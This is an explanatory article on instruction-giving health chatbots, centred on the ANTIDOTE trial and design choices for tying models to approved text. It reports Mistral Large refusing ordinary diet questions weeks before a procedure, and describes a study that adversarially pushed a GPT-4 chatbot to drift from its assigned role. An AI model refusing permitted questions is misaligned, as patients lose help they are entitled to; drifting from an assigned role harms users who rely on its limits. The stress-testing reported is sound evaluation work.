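# Chatbots that give instructions to patients and study participants: safety, reliability and oversight

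## What an instruction-giving chatbot does

Before a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel, the patient has to empty the bowel with a laxative solution. Typically, the patient drinks half at 6 pm the evening before and the other half six hours before the appointment. Some patients arrive with the second half still in hand because they assumed they should drink it at the hospital, and they end up rebooking. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes this mistake and reports that Ohio State University's medical centre postpones around 20% of its colonoscopies and endoscopies because patients have not read, understood or correctly carried out their instructions.

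An instruction-giving chatbot, or "AI guide", is a computer program that gives a patient or research participant set instructions one step at a time and takes questions along the way. Many designs also check that the person has understood a step before going on to the next. These conversations are meant to catch misunderstandings before the day of the procedure or study visit.

Explaining instructions has traditionally been nurses' work, and nurses probably still do most of it. Liu, Li and colleagues interviewed 14 nurses in China in 2025 for *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education* (2026). All of them had used chatbots in their clinical work, but only four had used one to educate patients. Hospitals are moving towards automation mostly because nurses are short of time.

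The cheap alternative to a chatbot is a leaflet, but leaflets are often too hard to read. US health bodies recommend a sixth-grade reading level, and discharge instructions exceed it by as many as four grades, according to *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* (2026). Readers also can't ask a leaflet questions. Kaumenova and colleagues regard that as the critical gap, and it is the main argument for a chatbot over a better leaflet. The evidence for this argument is mixed. *Enhancing Patient Education for Colonoscopy Preparation* (Ganayem, Alamour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways of teaching people to prepare for the procedure. In pooled trials, a phone call made adequate preparation about 17% more likely, and instructional videos, which can't answer questions, made it about 20% more likely. Those figures come from different sets of trials, so they don't settle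 which method is better, but they suggest that clear explanation accounts for a good part of the benefit.

### The jobs, and the approved text behind them

Hospitals and research teams use AI guides, or have tried to, for several kinds of work:

- Preparation for a procedure: what to eat, which medicines to stop, when to drink the laxative.
- Discharge instructions, which cover medicines, diet and follow-up appointments after a hospital stay.
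- The steps of a psychological exercise. deBettencourt, Sakthivel and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma*, had a chatbot lead volunteers through one. The exercise has a fixed order, which *Reducing Intrusive Trauma Memories Using a Brief Mental Imagery Competing Task Intervention* (2026) describes: a reminder of the memory, then the video game Tetris, played while rotating the blocks in the mind.
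- Research tasks, such as keeping a daily diary of symptoms in the way the study requires.
- Information about a study, for people deciding whether to join it.

In each case someone responsible has approved a text, so anyone can check whether a chatbot's message agrees with it. Diagnosis and open-ended therapy have no such text, because the right diagnosis depends on clinical judgement about the person, and a therapy conversation goes wherever the person takes it. Kaumenova and colleagues explicitly draw the contrast with diagnosis, arguing that coaching someone for a colonoscopy mainly tests whether a chatbot can follow instructions and reason about time.

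In one simulated conversation, a language model plays both the patient and the chatbot. Twelve days before the procedure, the patient asks whether she can eat a spinach salad. The chatbot says she can, and adds that the ban on leafy greens starts five days before the procedure. A rater can check both points against the instructions. The patient then asks whether the laxative will irritate her ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. The instructions don't cover this, and the chatbot refers her to her health care provider. A reply that refers the person to staff instead of answering is called a deferral.

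Deferrals may be common. The raters sorted 120 of the simulated patients' questions and found that the instructions answered 32 easily, 42 with some reasoning, and 46 not at all. The prompts had encouraged unusual questions, so real patients may well ask fewer of the last kind. Still, an AI guide needs a rule for what to do when the approved text doesn't answer a question.

### Scripted chatbots and the virtual discharge nurse

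The early AI guides were scripted chatbots. People wrote every message in advance, and the program only selected which one came next. The best-known examples come from the computer scientist Timothy Bickmore of Northeastern University, who worked with doctors at Boston Medical Center. *Taking the Time to Care* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, 2009) describes an animated nurse, named Louise or Elizabeth, on a touch screen that staff wheeled to the bedside. She went through a printed booklet of discharge instructions with the patient.

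A human nurse first entered the patient's medicines, diagnosis and appointments. The system printed the booklet, and the animated character then explained it page by page in a synthetic voice, pointing at an image of the page while the patient followed on paper. Patients answered by touching one of a few replies on the screen. The designers rejected speech recognition because hospital rooms are noisy and many of the patients had accents that the software of the day would have handled badly. The character's dialogue had 550 states, including 322 medication scripts that covered 2,254 medicines. The program inserted each patient's details into the dialogue, and physicians could review samples of the result before any patient heard it.

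The virtual nurse also checked patients' understanding with multiple-choice questions, which they could answer with the booklet open. In the first version, any mistake about medicines sent the patient back through the whole medication list, which typically took 19 minutes and visibly upset most test users. The revised version showed patients where in the booklet to find the answer. If they also failed a later test, the system alerted a human nurse.

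Nineteen hospital patients tried the virtual nurse before going home. Sessions averaged 40 minutes and left an average of 2.4 unresolved issues per patient for a human nurse to follow up. When asked whom they would rather hear the information from, 74% chose the virtual nurse over their doctors or nurses, most often because it gave them more time and more information. The group was very small, however, and the figure measures only preference. *Usability of Conversational Agents by Patients with Inadequate Health Literacy* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2010), a later report from a larger trial, found that 78% of 143 patients gave the top score for satisfaction, but it also lacks health results because the researchers were still blind to them.

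It is less clear whether the virtual nurse, Louise, kept people out of hospital. In a randomised trial of 749 patients, the programme she automated cut hospital visits in the month after discharge by 30% when a human nurse did the teaching. Jack and Bickmore (2010), in *The Re-Engineered Hospital Discharge Program to Decrease Rehospitalization*, calculated that Louise took on 30 of the 81 minutes a nurse spent on this work, and projected savings of $145 per patient. The projection assumes that patients do as well with Louise as with a person. The trial meant to test her enrolled 832 patients, but its registry entry, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Educational and Supportive Interventions to Prevent Cardiopulmonary Rehospitalization*, contains no results. The patients who got the virtual nurse also got automated telephone follow-up, so even a clear success would not have shown which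 of the two had helped.

The recipe spread all the same. Of 34 articles on simple virtual humans in health interventions that *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* (2020) reviewed, 27 relied on the same core technology, with scripted fragments of dialogue and a menu of replies. (Hospitals now also use "virtual nursing" for something quite different, a human nurse who works with patients from a remote location.)

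### Generative chatbots

Unlike a scripted chatbot, a generative chatbot can respond to questions its writers did not foresee, because a large language model composes its messages on the spot. The model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It builds a reply one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. Because chance usually plays some part in the choice, two patients who ask the same question can get different wording, and sometimes different content. ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that brought these models to the public in November 2022, reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (2026). From 2023 on, new work on patient education usually started with language models.

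Developers have two common ways to tie a model to an approved text. One is the system prompt, a set of directions that the developer writes and the model receives with every conversation. It might contain the chatbot's role, its limits and the instructions themselves. A bowel-preparation sheet is short enough to include in full, and Kaumenova and colleagues put one in their system prompt, along with sample conversations that showed correct answers.

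The other method is retrieval, which suits a hospital with hundreds of documents. A search program finds passages in the approved documents that seem to match the patient's question, and passes them to the model along with the question. This adds a source of error, because the search may fetch the passage for a different procedure. With either method, the approved text makes a faithful answer more likely, but the model can still depart from it, and nobody reads the message before the patient does.

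Some products combine scripted and generative designs. Wysa, a mental health chatbot that began as scripted, now uses generative AI within a framework of fixed rules, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (2026). In an AI guide, people can similarly write the dose and the time, while the model words the answers to follow-up questions.

### Teach-back, and three things called a summary

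Good nurses use a method called teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. They use it instead of asking patients whether they have understood, because patients tend to answer yes either way. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, describes the method in a guide for clinics. The nurse gives a small chunk of information, asks for it back, and moves on only when the patient has it right. If something is wrong or missing, the nurse explains it in a different way and asks again. Patients may look at their handouts but should not read them aloud, and a patient who repeats the nurse's exact words may not have understood them. Nurses present teach-back as a check on how well they explained, so that patients don't feel tested.

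It would have been useful to ask the patient with the laxative what she planned to do with the second half of the solution. The virtual discharge nurse could not have asked this as an open question, because patients could respond only by touching buttons. A language model can read a free-text answer and compare it with a list of key points, which the answer must include before the AI guide moves on. If the time of the second dose is missing or wrong, the AI guide sends corrective feedback, a message that identifies the problem and asks the person to try again. Models sometimes accept inadequate answers and reject adequate ones.

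Teach-back, even by a chatbot, can't confirm that a patient is able to carry out an instruction. AHRQ notes that many patients who correctly describe when and how much medicine to take still get the dose wrong when asked to demonstrate it. For manual tasks, such as using an inhaler, the agency recommends that staff watch the patient do it.

Writers on this subject use the word "summary" for three different things, which makes claims about them easy to confuse. A restatement is the patient's own account of the instructions, which the AI guide judges. If the patient writes that she will drink the second half at the hospital, the restatement is wrong, and the check is meant to catch such errors. A recap is the AI guide's closing summary of the instructions it has given. An error there is more serious, because a patient who had understood everything may now follow the wrong version. A plain-language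 summary is a clinical text, such as a discharge note full of abbreviations, that a model has rewritten so that the patient can read it. It doesn't require a conversation, and the patient may have no way to notice that a line is missing.

### Safety and reliability

A chatbot is safe if it doesn't cause harm, and reliable if it does its job the same way each time. Because safety and reliability often fail together, an evaluator may measure one and assume the other.

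A chatbot can reliably give unsafe instructions. If the approved script of a scripted chatbot omits the need for someone to drive the patient home, every patient gets the same incomplete message, and those who come alone may lose their appointment. Kaumenova and colleagues class this kind of omission as a harmful error, one that could injure the person or spoil the procedure if they acted on it. Reliability can also fail with little danger. In the same study, Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, refused to answer many questions about diet when the conversation took place many days before the procedure. A patient who asks about a salad three weeks ahead and gets no answer loses some time and may become impatient with the chatbot.

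A model that makes fewer errors can still have a higher share of potentially harmful ones. Among the four models whose replies people rated, OpenAI's o3 made the fewest errors, 17, but 11 of them were potentially harmful, the highest share of the four. Only about a third of Mistral Large's errors were potentially harmful, but it made so many more errors that 37 were in that category, so a patient would still have been safer with o3.

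## A worked case: the trial in which a chatbot replaced the human guide

In 2024 an American company, Ruby Neurotech, tested an AI guide in place of the trained person who had led people through a treatment for intrusive memories, the unwanted mental images that often follow a traumatic event. deBettencourt and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, published the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in December 2025. They call the system ANTIDOTE. Its chatbot used teach-back throughout its conversations, which the researchers later graded, so the trial gives a fairly close view of how the AI guide behaved. The treatment did well, but the trial can't show whether the chatbot did as well as a person.

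### The treatment and its human guides

In the treatment, called the imagery-competing task intervention, a person is reminded of an intrusive memory and then plays Tetris or a similar game for 15 to 20 minutes, rotating the blocks mentally. Scoring well is not the aim. Intrusive memories are mostly visual, and the developers think that rotating blocks in the mind uses the same limited capacity as holding a mental picture, so the recalled memory competes with the game and becomes somewhat less vivid.

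Someone who plays only to win, or who dwells on the memory, isn't following the treatment as designed. The earlier trials therefore gave each participant one session with a human guide.

In those trials the treatment looked effective. Kanstrup, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, randomised 144 Swedish healthcare workers to the game or to a podcast about philosophy. Five weeks later, the median number of intrusive memories per week was one in the game group and five in the podcast group. Iyadurai, Highfield and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing intrusive memories after trauma via an imagery-competing task intervention*, found a median of one in the treated group and ten in the comparison group among 86 British intensive care staff, but the comparison group was only waiting for treatment. In a pilot with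 41 emergency department patients, those who received the treatment had 48% fewer intrusive memories after one week than those who listened to a podcast, according to *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task*. However, deBettencourt and colleagues mention a trial in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder that found no benefit.

The guides needed a lot of preparation. In Sweden they watched a slide presentation, took a four-session online course, practised in role-play, and then worked with real participants while a trainer watched and corrected them. Supervisors rated their competence and met with them as a group every two weeks. The British guides, two clinical psychologists and a research assistant, practised until they met set criteria, and a colleague watched their first sessions live. Each session took about an hour.

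Even so, the guides didn't do all the teaching. Both trials used explanatory videos and short quizzes, while the guide answered questions and kept the participant on track by phone or video call. Guides may also need less training. In the Icelandic case series of eight women, *Reducing Intrusive Trauma Memories Using a Brief Mental Imagery Competing Task Intervention*, the guides were psychology students with no specialist training in mental health. A chatbot is therefore only one of several ways to make the treatment cheaper.

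### How the AI guide worked

ANTIDOTE's volunteers had no trauma to treat, so the researchers used distressing film clips as a mild substitute. Each participant sat alone in a quiet room and watched about 11 minutes of clips, including car crashes, war footage and surgery. After a ten-minute rest, participants typed short descriptions of the worst moments. Half of them, chosen at random, then played the block game for 15 minutes, while the other half listened to a podcast about classical piano. For the next week, everyone recorded any intrusive memories of the film in an online diary.

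The AI guide was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that is now several generations old. The developers customized it only with a prompt, giving it no extra training and no documents to search. It held up to five separate conversations with each participant. The grades in the table are averages of human raters' scores on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Conversation | What the AI guide explained | Average grade |
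|---|---|---|
| The film | Becoming immersed in the scenes, as if they were happening to oneself or a loved one | 4.01 |
| The game (treatment group only) | The controls, and picturing the blocks in different positions instead of chasing points | 4.00 |
| Intrusive memories | What counts as one | 4.07 |
| Reasons for the diary | Why the study needs an accurate record | 3.72 |
| Using the diary | How to make entries, alongside video tutorials and a practice page | 4.27 |

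Every conversation followed the same routine:

1. The chatbot explained a short part of the instructions.
2. It asked the participant for a restatement.
3. It compared the restatement with the original instructions. If a key point was missing, it sent corrective feedback.
4. Once it judged the restatement complete, it went on to the next part.
5. After the last part, it gave a recap of all the instructions.

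Participants could ask a question at any point, and the chatbot answered it before continuing from where it had stopped. The same model explained the instructions, judged the restatements and wrote the recap. No person or second program checked its decisions during the session. The article mentions no limit on the number of attempts.

The developers kept the chatbot out of the two tasks in which participants were most likely to disclose something private, describing the worst moments of the film and filling in the diary. For both, participants followed fixed text on a screen and typed into a form. The risk was small with a film, but a patient would be describing real events. Participants could still volunteer personal details in their other conversations with the chatbot. As possible additions, deBettencourt and colleagues suggest automatic content moderation and answers drawn from retrieved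 documents.

Fixed text seems to have worked well for the first of these tasks. All 591 descriptions of bad moments that participants typed matched something in the film. This suggests that a chatbot isn't necessary for every step. It doesn't show that text would have been enough for the whole session, because describing a scene is easier than learning to rotate blocks in the mind.

A human guide who knows that one person is getting the real treatment and another a podcast may unintentionally sound more hopeful with the first, and the guides in the Swedish and British trials did know. The developers kept information about the trial groups out of ANTIDOTE's prompts, including the fact that there were two, and the chatbot had no access to a participant's earlier conversations. Four of the five conversations therefore started from the same prompt whichever group the person was in. This is an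 advantage of using a chatbot in research that would be hard to get with people.

### What happened to the memories

Over the week, participants who played the game recorded an average of 11.62 intrusive memories, and those who heard the podcast recorded 21.00. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers had a computer randomly reshuffle the participants between the two groups 100,000 times. About 1% of the reshuffles gave a gap at least as large (p=0.01). The difference is about half a standard deviation (d=0.49), which researchers usually call a medium effect.

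The finding also holds when some participants are excluded. The number of memories varied greatly between participants, and a few had very many. The supplement to the June 2025 preprint by deBettencourt and colleagues describes a typing error in the study plan that would have excluded 20 participants as outliers. Even without those 20, the game group had fewer memories (7.22 versus 11.31).

An attention task at the end of the session showed no effect. Participants did a dull task in which blurred stills from the film occasionally appeared, and pressed a key whenever they had an intrusive memory. The game group averaged 51.10 presses and the podcast group 48.04. An earlier experiment with a similar task had found a difference. Participants didn't describe these memories, so nobody could check what they were counting. The diary is the more usual measure, but it was the only one that showed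 a benefit.

Both groups had the AI guide, however. The trial compares a game with a podcast among people whom a chatbot had instructed. It doesn't compare the chatbot with a human guide, a video or a page of text. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the game and randomise the way they learned to play it. (The podcast group read its task instructions as fixed text, so the game group had one more conversation. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.)

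The closest thing to a comparison with human guides comes from older laboratory experiments in which a person led the treatment after a similar film. The treatment reduced intrusive memories by 52%, 54% and 70% in those experiments, against about 45% with ANTIDOTE. deBettencourt and colleagues call these results similar. All three older figures are higher, but the experiments used different volunteers at different times, and a gap of this size between separate experiments could easily be due to chance.

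The chatbot doesn't seem to have ruined the treatment. If it had left most people badly confused about the game, the benefit would probably have been smaller. But the trial had no group that played the game without any coaching, which weakens this inference. The game may work nearly as well for people who have barely understood the part about mental rotation.

A human guide also watches the participant. The researchers used an eye tracker for this instead, since pupils tend to widen with mental effort. Participants' pupils were wider during the game than at rest, and they widened further as the game got harder. This suggests that participants were making an effort, although the researchers did not control the brightness of the screen, which also affects pupil size. They analysed the recordings only afterwards, so the system could not respond when someone's attention drifted.

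### When staff had to step in

deBettencourt and colleagues describe the system as fully automated. The preprint's supplement shows that it wasn't so for everyone. Six of the 100 participants got instruction in person from an experimenter in place of the AI guide: two because time was short, two because they weren't engaging, and two because they didn't understand. The experimenter presumably took over only part of the session, since all 100 completed several conversations with the chatbot.

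Excluding those six, and five others who had technical problems or fell asleep, hardly changed the treatment result; the averages were then 12.09 and 20.13. But the need for staff help matters a good deal to anyone planning to run an AI guide, because the participants were healthy adults aged 18 to 65, fluent in English, and 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. If 6% of such a group needed help, a hospital should probably expect a higher share among its patients, some of whom will be ill, frightened or poor readers. Patients at home would also have no experimenter in the next room to help them.

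Time was also a problem. Five participants didn't finish the last conversation, which was about using the diary. Four ran out of time, and one stopped engaging and fell asleep. Two of the five hadn't finished the previous conversation either. Checking every restatement takes time, and it can take a lot if the chatbot doesn't limit the number of attempts.

Neither the article nor the preprint's supplement reports how often the AI guide refused a restatement, which would be very useful to know. They also don't report how many attempts people needed or how many refusals were mistaken. The logs must contain this information, so the researchers could still work it out.

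### How well the AI guide explained things

Two human raters graded more than 400 conversations. They used a scoring guide, or rubric, based closely on the one that had served to train the human guides. The developers had not used it when they wrote the prompts, so they hadn't tuned the chatbot to score well on it. The scale runs as follows:

- 0: no explanation, or an incomprehensible one
- 1: major problems, with key elements missing
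- 2: lacking in detail or clarity, and hard to understand
- 3: problems that interfere with the person's understanding; too strict or too permissive
- 4: competent, with minor problems; slightly strict or slightly permissive
- 5: accurate, with minimal issues
- 6: accurate and efficient, even when the participant has difficulties

The average grade across participants was 4.01, and it was almost the same for the game group (4.02) and the podcast group (4.00). So the typical conversation was competent, with some small fault. deBettencourt and colleagues note that the chatbot fell short of the top score, which they would ideally expect from a trained human guide. They don't report what human guides score, so it is unclear whether 4.01 is worse than a typical guide's score or about the same.

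The rubric can also give a grade of 4 to conversations with quite different errors. A slightly strict chatbot may refuse a good answer (a false rejection), which takes time and tries the person's patience. If the chatbot is slightly permissive, it may let a misunderstanding through (a false pass), and the person then does the wrong thing. A false pass is usually far worse for a patient about to stop a medicine.

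The average also doesn't show how bad the worst conversations were. The raters gave whole-number grades, so an average of 3.72 for the conversation about the reasons for the diary means that some of those conversations got a 3 or less. Under the rubric, those grades mean that faults interfered with understanding. The article doesn't report how many conversations got them. Such faults could do little harm in a film experiment, but a hospital would want to know how common they were before it considered the average.

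The raters discussed each conversation and agreed on a single grade. This is a reasonable way to reach a careful judgement, but it leaves no record of how much they disagreed at first. If two trained people often differ by a point or more, the difference between a 4 and a 5 means little. Consensus grading can also let one rater sway the other. Grading even 50 of the conversations separately, before any discussion, would have shown how closely the raters agreed.

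deBettencourt and colleagues mention two faults. The AI guide was pedantic and didn't accept paraphrases readily enough, and some participants copied its wording instead of using their own. They don't connect the two, but the first may well have encouraged the second, because a person whose own words have just been refused has a good reason to paste in the chatbot's. The copied restatement then passes without showing whether the person understood. Newer models may be more tolerant of paraphrase, but that tolerance may also lead them to accept more wrong answers.

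The diaries offer another check on whether people understood what an intrusive memory is, since those who misunderstood would have recorded the wrong things. The researchers read all 1,631 entries and excluded the 8.03% that were blank or didn't fit the study's definition. With the corrected counts, the game group still had fewer memories, 10.70 against 19.62. deBettencourt and colleagues take the low rate of corrections as a sign that the AI guide had explained the diary successfully.

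This is a good sign, but it can't be credited to the chatbot alone. Participants also watched video tutorials and received a daily email reminder, and the diary opened with a page of instructions that included the definition, followed by a worked example. People with all of that and no chatbot might have done just as well. The review could also find only some of the possible mistakes. If a participant wrongly thought that a fleeting image didn't count and left it out, the review would have missed the error.

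Participants gave the AI guide an average rating of 4.41 out of 5 across four statements about whether it was easy to understand, easy to use, good at making sure they had understood, and free of unexpected or inappropriate content. Only 72 of the 100 participants answered, because the survey came at the end of the session and some ran out of time. Those people may have had the longest and most frustrating conversations, so the true average could be lower.

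The researchers also read all the logs for harmful or offensive content and found none. But a few hundred conversations about a film and a game can't rule out rare problems.

### The AI grader

Grading hundreds of conversations by hand took the two raters a long time, so the researchers tested whether a language model could do it. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the same rubric and the text of one conversation at a time, and asked for a grade and a brief justification. Its grades averaged 4.08, close to the human raters' average of 4.01. deBettencourt and colleagues conclude that AI grading is a scalable alternative to human grading.

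Equal averages only weakly support this. Suppose the human raters give one conversation a 3 and another a 5, and the AI grader gives the first a 5 and the second a 3. Both average 4, but the AI grader has picked the wrong conversation as the poor one. A hospital would use an AI grader mostly to find poor conversations for staff to read.

The rank correlation is more informative. It measures how closely two graders agree on the order of participants, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Here it was a moderate 0.52. Staff who used this AI grader to choose which logs to read would do better than choosing at random, but would probably miss many of the worst ones. The correlation is based on each participant's average over four or five conversations. Averaging tends to smooth out errors, so agreement on single conversations may well be lower.

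The AI grader's typical error was 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 6 (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses). This is less reassuring than it looks, because the participants' averages hardly varied. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.46 points, so a program that gave every participant 4.01 would have made errors of about the same size.

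Nobody measured how well two human raters agree with each other, so it is also unclear how good the AI grader's 0.52 is. It would be as good as anyone could ask if human raters agreed no better than that, but poor if they reached 0.9. The trial is also a weak test of whether the AI grader would recognise a terrible conversation, because most of the conversations were decent. The researchers could have tested this by adding conversations with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing key point or a plainly wrong restatement that the chatbot approved.

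### Company ties and further trials

The three authors from Ruby Neurotech own shares in the company. The fourth, the psychologist Emily Holmes, developed the treatment and holds a trademark for it through her own company. Between them, the authors designed the study, collected the data and analysed it, with funding from Wellcome Leap. The article doesn't identify the two raters.

Such ties are common when a company tests its own product, and the main result has some protection against the bias they can cause. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered their prediction that the game group would record fewer intrusive memories, along with their method for counting them. They registered no other prediction, so the grades, the survey analysis, the diary review and the AI grader are all exploratory, and the researchers were free to decide afterwards what to measure and how to present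 it. The findings about the chatbot may still be right, but they are less protected against bias than the main result about the game.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the chatbot. The researchers share the memory counts and the eye-tracking data, but their description of the shared files doesn't mention the conversations, and they withhold proprietary material. The article describes the prompt but doesn't print it. Another team could repeat the experiment with its own prompt, but would then be testing a different AI guide.

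No trial of ANTIDOTE in people with real trauma seems to have appeared by December 2026. deBettencourt and colleagues propose more laboratory work first, and trials with trauma survivors only if that goes well. Research on the treatment has continued without the AI guide. Beckenstrom and colleagues (2026), in *A brief, digital, imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories*, tested it in British healthcare staff against a music-listening task and usual care. Participants in the game and music groups again had one guided session, after which they could carry on alone.

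## Deciding which steps the chatbot may word for itself

In ANTIDOTE, GPT-4 worded almost all of the coaching, and static text covered only the tasks in which people might reveal something private. At each step, anyone who builds an AI guide can write every message in advance, write only the instructions and let a language model answer questions about them, or give the model a prompt and let it word the whole conversation. Unless every message is fixed, they also have to decide whether the model itself or an ordinary program around it keeps track of the steps.

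### Fixed text for every step

With fixed text, a clinician can read every message before any patient does, and every patient sees the same dose and time. If someone finds a mistake, one correction fixes it for everyone. The text also stays the same until a person edits it, so a hospital can keep using exactly what researchers tested.

Nobody can foresee everything people will type to a chatbot. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Tessa, a scripted chatbot that led women at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations. The team wrote Tessa's messages, then spent six months reviewing the logs, which held 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small goal for healthy eating, one user answered "Don't eat", and the scripted reply praised the user's hard work.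 The team replaced the praise with thanks for thinking about the question, which no longer rewards the answer but still doesn't address it.

Other failures came from the rules that selected the messages. One user wrote that talking badly about her body was only hurting her, which set off a crisis module that asked about suicide. She said no, got stuck in a loop for ten more lines, and never came back. Another user turned down a challenge with "No, sorry", and Tessa answered "Great!" because an algorithm had classed the reply as positive. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this algorithm means Tessa was never truly rule-based. That is a fair point about the label, but the algorithm could only choose among messages that people had written. Its errors could lead Tessa to congratulate someone at the wrong moment, but not to make up a diet.

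The repairs took fairly little time. Reading the logs took at most 60 hours over the six months, not counting meetings and the work of making changes. From March 2020 on, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of comments. A narrow script can evidently become quite good, though the reviewers may have missed some errors because they had no set criteria and were judging their own team's script.

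Designers still choose fixed text for this group of patients. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with one rule-based chatbot in everyday use, and *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a trial of another.

### Fixed instructions with generated answers

Suppose a patient asks whether lime jelly counts as a clear liquid. If a scripted chatbot has no answer, it can only say so and repeat its last message. In a mixed design, people write the instruction about clear liquids and the model uses it to answer the question. This is much less rigid, and the model still doesn't word the dose. The risk is now in the answers, where the model may add something that isn't in the approved text or be led by the patient's questions into a role it wasn't assigned.

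Waaler, Hussain and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health* (2025) by using "agents", meaning separate prompts to language models, each with one narrow job. Their chatbot, built on GPT-4, answers questions about schizophrenia from a patient manual of about 12,000 words. Before the user sees an answer, one agent compares it with the passage it cites, another looks for claims without a citation, and a third checks the tone and role. A cheaper model makes these checks first, and GPT-4 repeats them if anything looks doubtful. If GPT-4 rejects the answer, another agent rewrites it. The chatbot also receives the criticism, which should make the same error less likely later in the conversation.

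To test the system, the researchers talked with the chatbot until it began to drift, then had another model push it further towards acting as an expert on diet, social skills or activism. Three raters scored 36 answers given with the checks on and 36 given with the checks off, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the checks on, 29 answers scored at least 3, compared with 3 answers with the checks off.

The difference is large, but the scoring favours the checks. An answer that went beyond the manual still got full marks if it admitted this and told the user to verify the information, and the agents' tasks include adding such a line. The test therefore shows that the chatbot disclosed missing sources much more often with the checks on, but not that its advice was right. Even with the checks, 7 of the 36 answers fell short. The test was deliberately hard, and no patients took part.

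Waaler and colleagues also suggest making the checks stricter as the stakes rise. The model can have some freedom in answering a question about the benefits of walking, but if someone asks whether to quit their medication, the chatbot should only repeat the source. This may be the study's most useful idea for an AI guide, and it is easy to apply because the program can display the approved passage directly instead of having the model copy it.

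### Generated wording throughout

Generated wording suits steps in which a sensible reply depends on what the person has just said. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o lead 100 employees of a technology company through 11 questions about a stressful situation at work. Their prompt listed the questions in order and had the model acknowledge each answer and ask for more detail about vague ones. Because models tend to stray from the task in long conversations, the prompt also had the model draft each reply, check it against the current question and revise it if necessary.

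Average stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. There was no comparison group, so writing about the problem without a chatbot might have helped as much. Some participants still felt that they were talking to a script, and one complained of being asked questions they had already answered. The researchers did not systematically check whether the replies kept to the method, so it is unclear how well the self-check worked. Skipping a question probably does little harm in an exercise like this one, but a patient may lose the appointment if an AI guide leaves out the instruction to take the second half of the laxative.

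### Keeping the list of steps outside the model

In both ANTIDOTE and the stress exercise, the order of the steps within a conversation existed only as text in the prompt. The model had to work out from the conversation so far where it was and what came next. The alternative is to have an ordinary program hold the list and call on the model for one small task at a time. In an AI guide, this could work as follows:

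1. The program looks up the current step, with its approved text and key points.
2. It displays the approved text, or sends the model that step alone and asks for a wording.
3. When the patient replies, the program sends the reply and the key points to the model and asks which points are missing.
4. A written rule then decides whether to go on, ask again or call a member of staff.

In this design, the model can't skip a step because it never chooses the next one. It can still word a step badly or wrongly report that the patient has understood.

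*Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in chatbots that collect answers from cancer patients after treatment. The "end-to-end" version gave a model the whole form and left everything to it. The researchers tried this version with Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4.1. The modular version kept the form in a program, which used Qwen-plus to word the questions and extract the answers. Qwen-plus also simulated three patients, one concise, one wordy, and one vague and often off the subject.

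All three end-to-end models coped with a form of 10 questions. On one with 53 questions, some of which depended on earlier answers, they often failed:

| Error on the 53-question form | Qwen-plus | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the conversation too early | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Skipped or missed questions | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Followed the wrong branch | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Repeated questions | 11 | 23 | 15 |
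| Altered questions | 12 | 13 | 18 |

The article doesn't give the number of conversations behind these counts. If each model talked ten times with each simulated patient, as the method description suggests, Qwen-plus ended about two thirds of its conversations early. On a simpler 45-question form, GPT-4.1 never finished within the 80-turn limit. The modular version extracted answers about as accurately on long forms as on short ones, while end-to-end Qwen-plus was less accurate on the longer forms.

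The modular version also needed 46.73% fewer turns on average, but this is little evidence about control, because the program had grouped related questions so that the chatbot could ask several at once. An AI guide that gave several instructions at once might be harder to follow. The accuracy comparison isn't quite fair either, because the modular version could look up examples of correctly extracted answers, and the researchers had generated those examples with the same three simulated patients. They also don't give a matching error count for the modular version.

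Still, the case for outside control doesn't depend much on these numbers. A program that works through a list will reach every item, and engineers can test its rules. Newer models surely lose their place less often, but a hospital gains little by relying on them for what a few lines of ordinary code can do. The main drawback is that someone has to foresee the exceptions. If the rule is to repeat a question until the patient answers it properly, a confused patient may never get past it, so the program needs a limit on attempts and a member of staff to take over.

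### Why long conversations lose earlier instructions

For each reply, a language model processes its instructions and the conversation so far as one long text. As the conversation grows, the instructions become a smaller part of that text, and it contains more details that may conflict with them. The model's own earlier replies also serve as examples of how to continue, so one departure from the instructions makes another more likely. When the checks were off in the schizophrenia study, the chatbot rarely recovered once it had drifted from its instructions.

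*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle long medical conversations. Its 400 conversations average 22 turns, with a maximum of 52. Each ends with a request that the model can answer properly only by using earlier turns. In one, the user asks about several people's symptoms, then asks how "he" should be treated. In another, the prompt forbids subjects other than medicine, and the user asks for some fun games. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, passed 59.75% of the cases.

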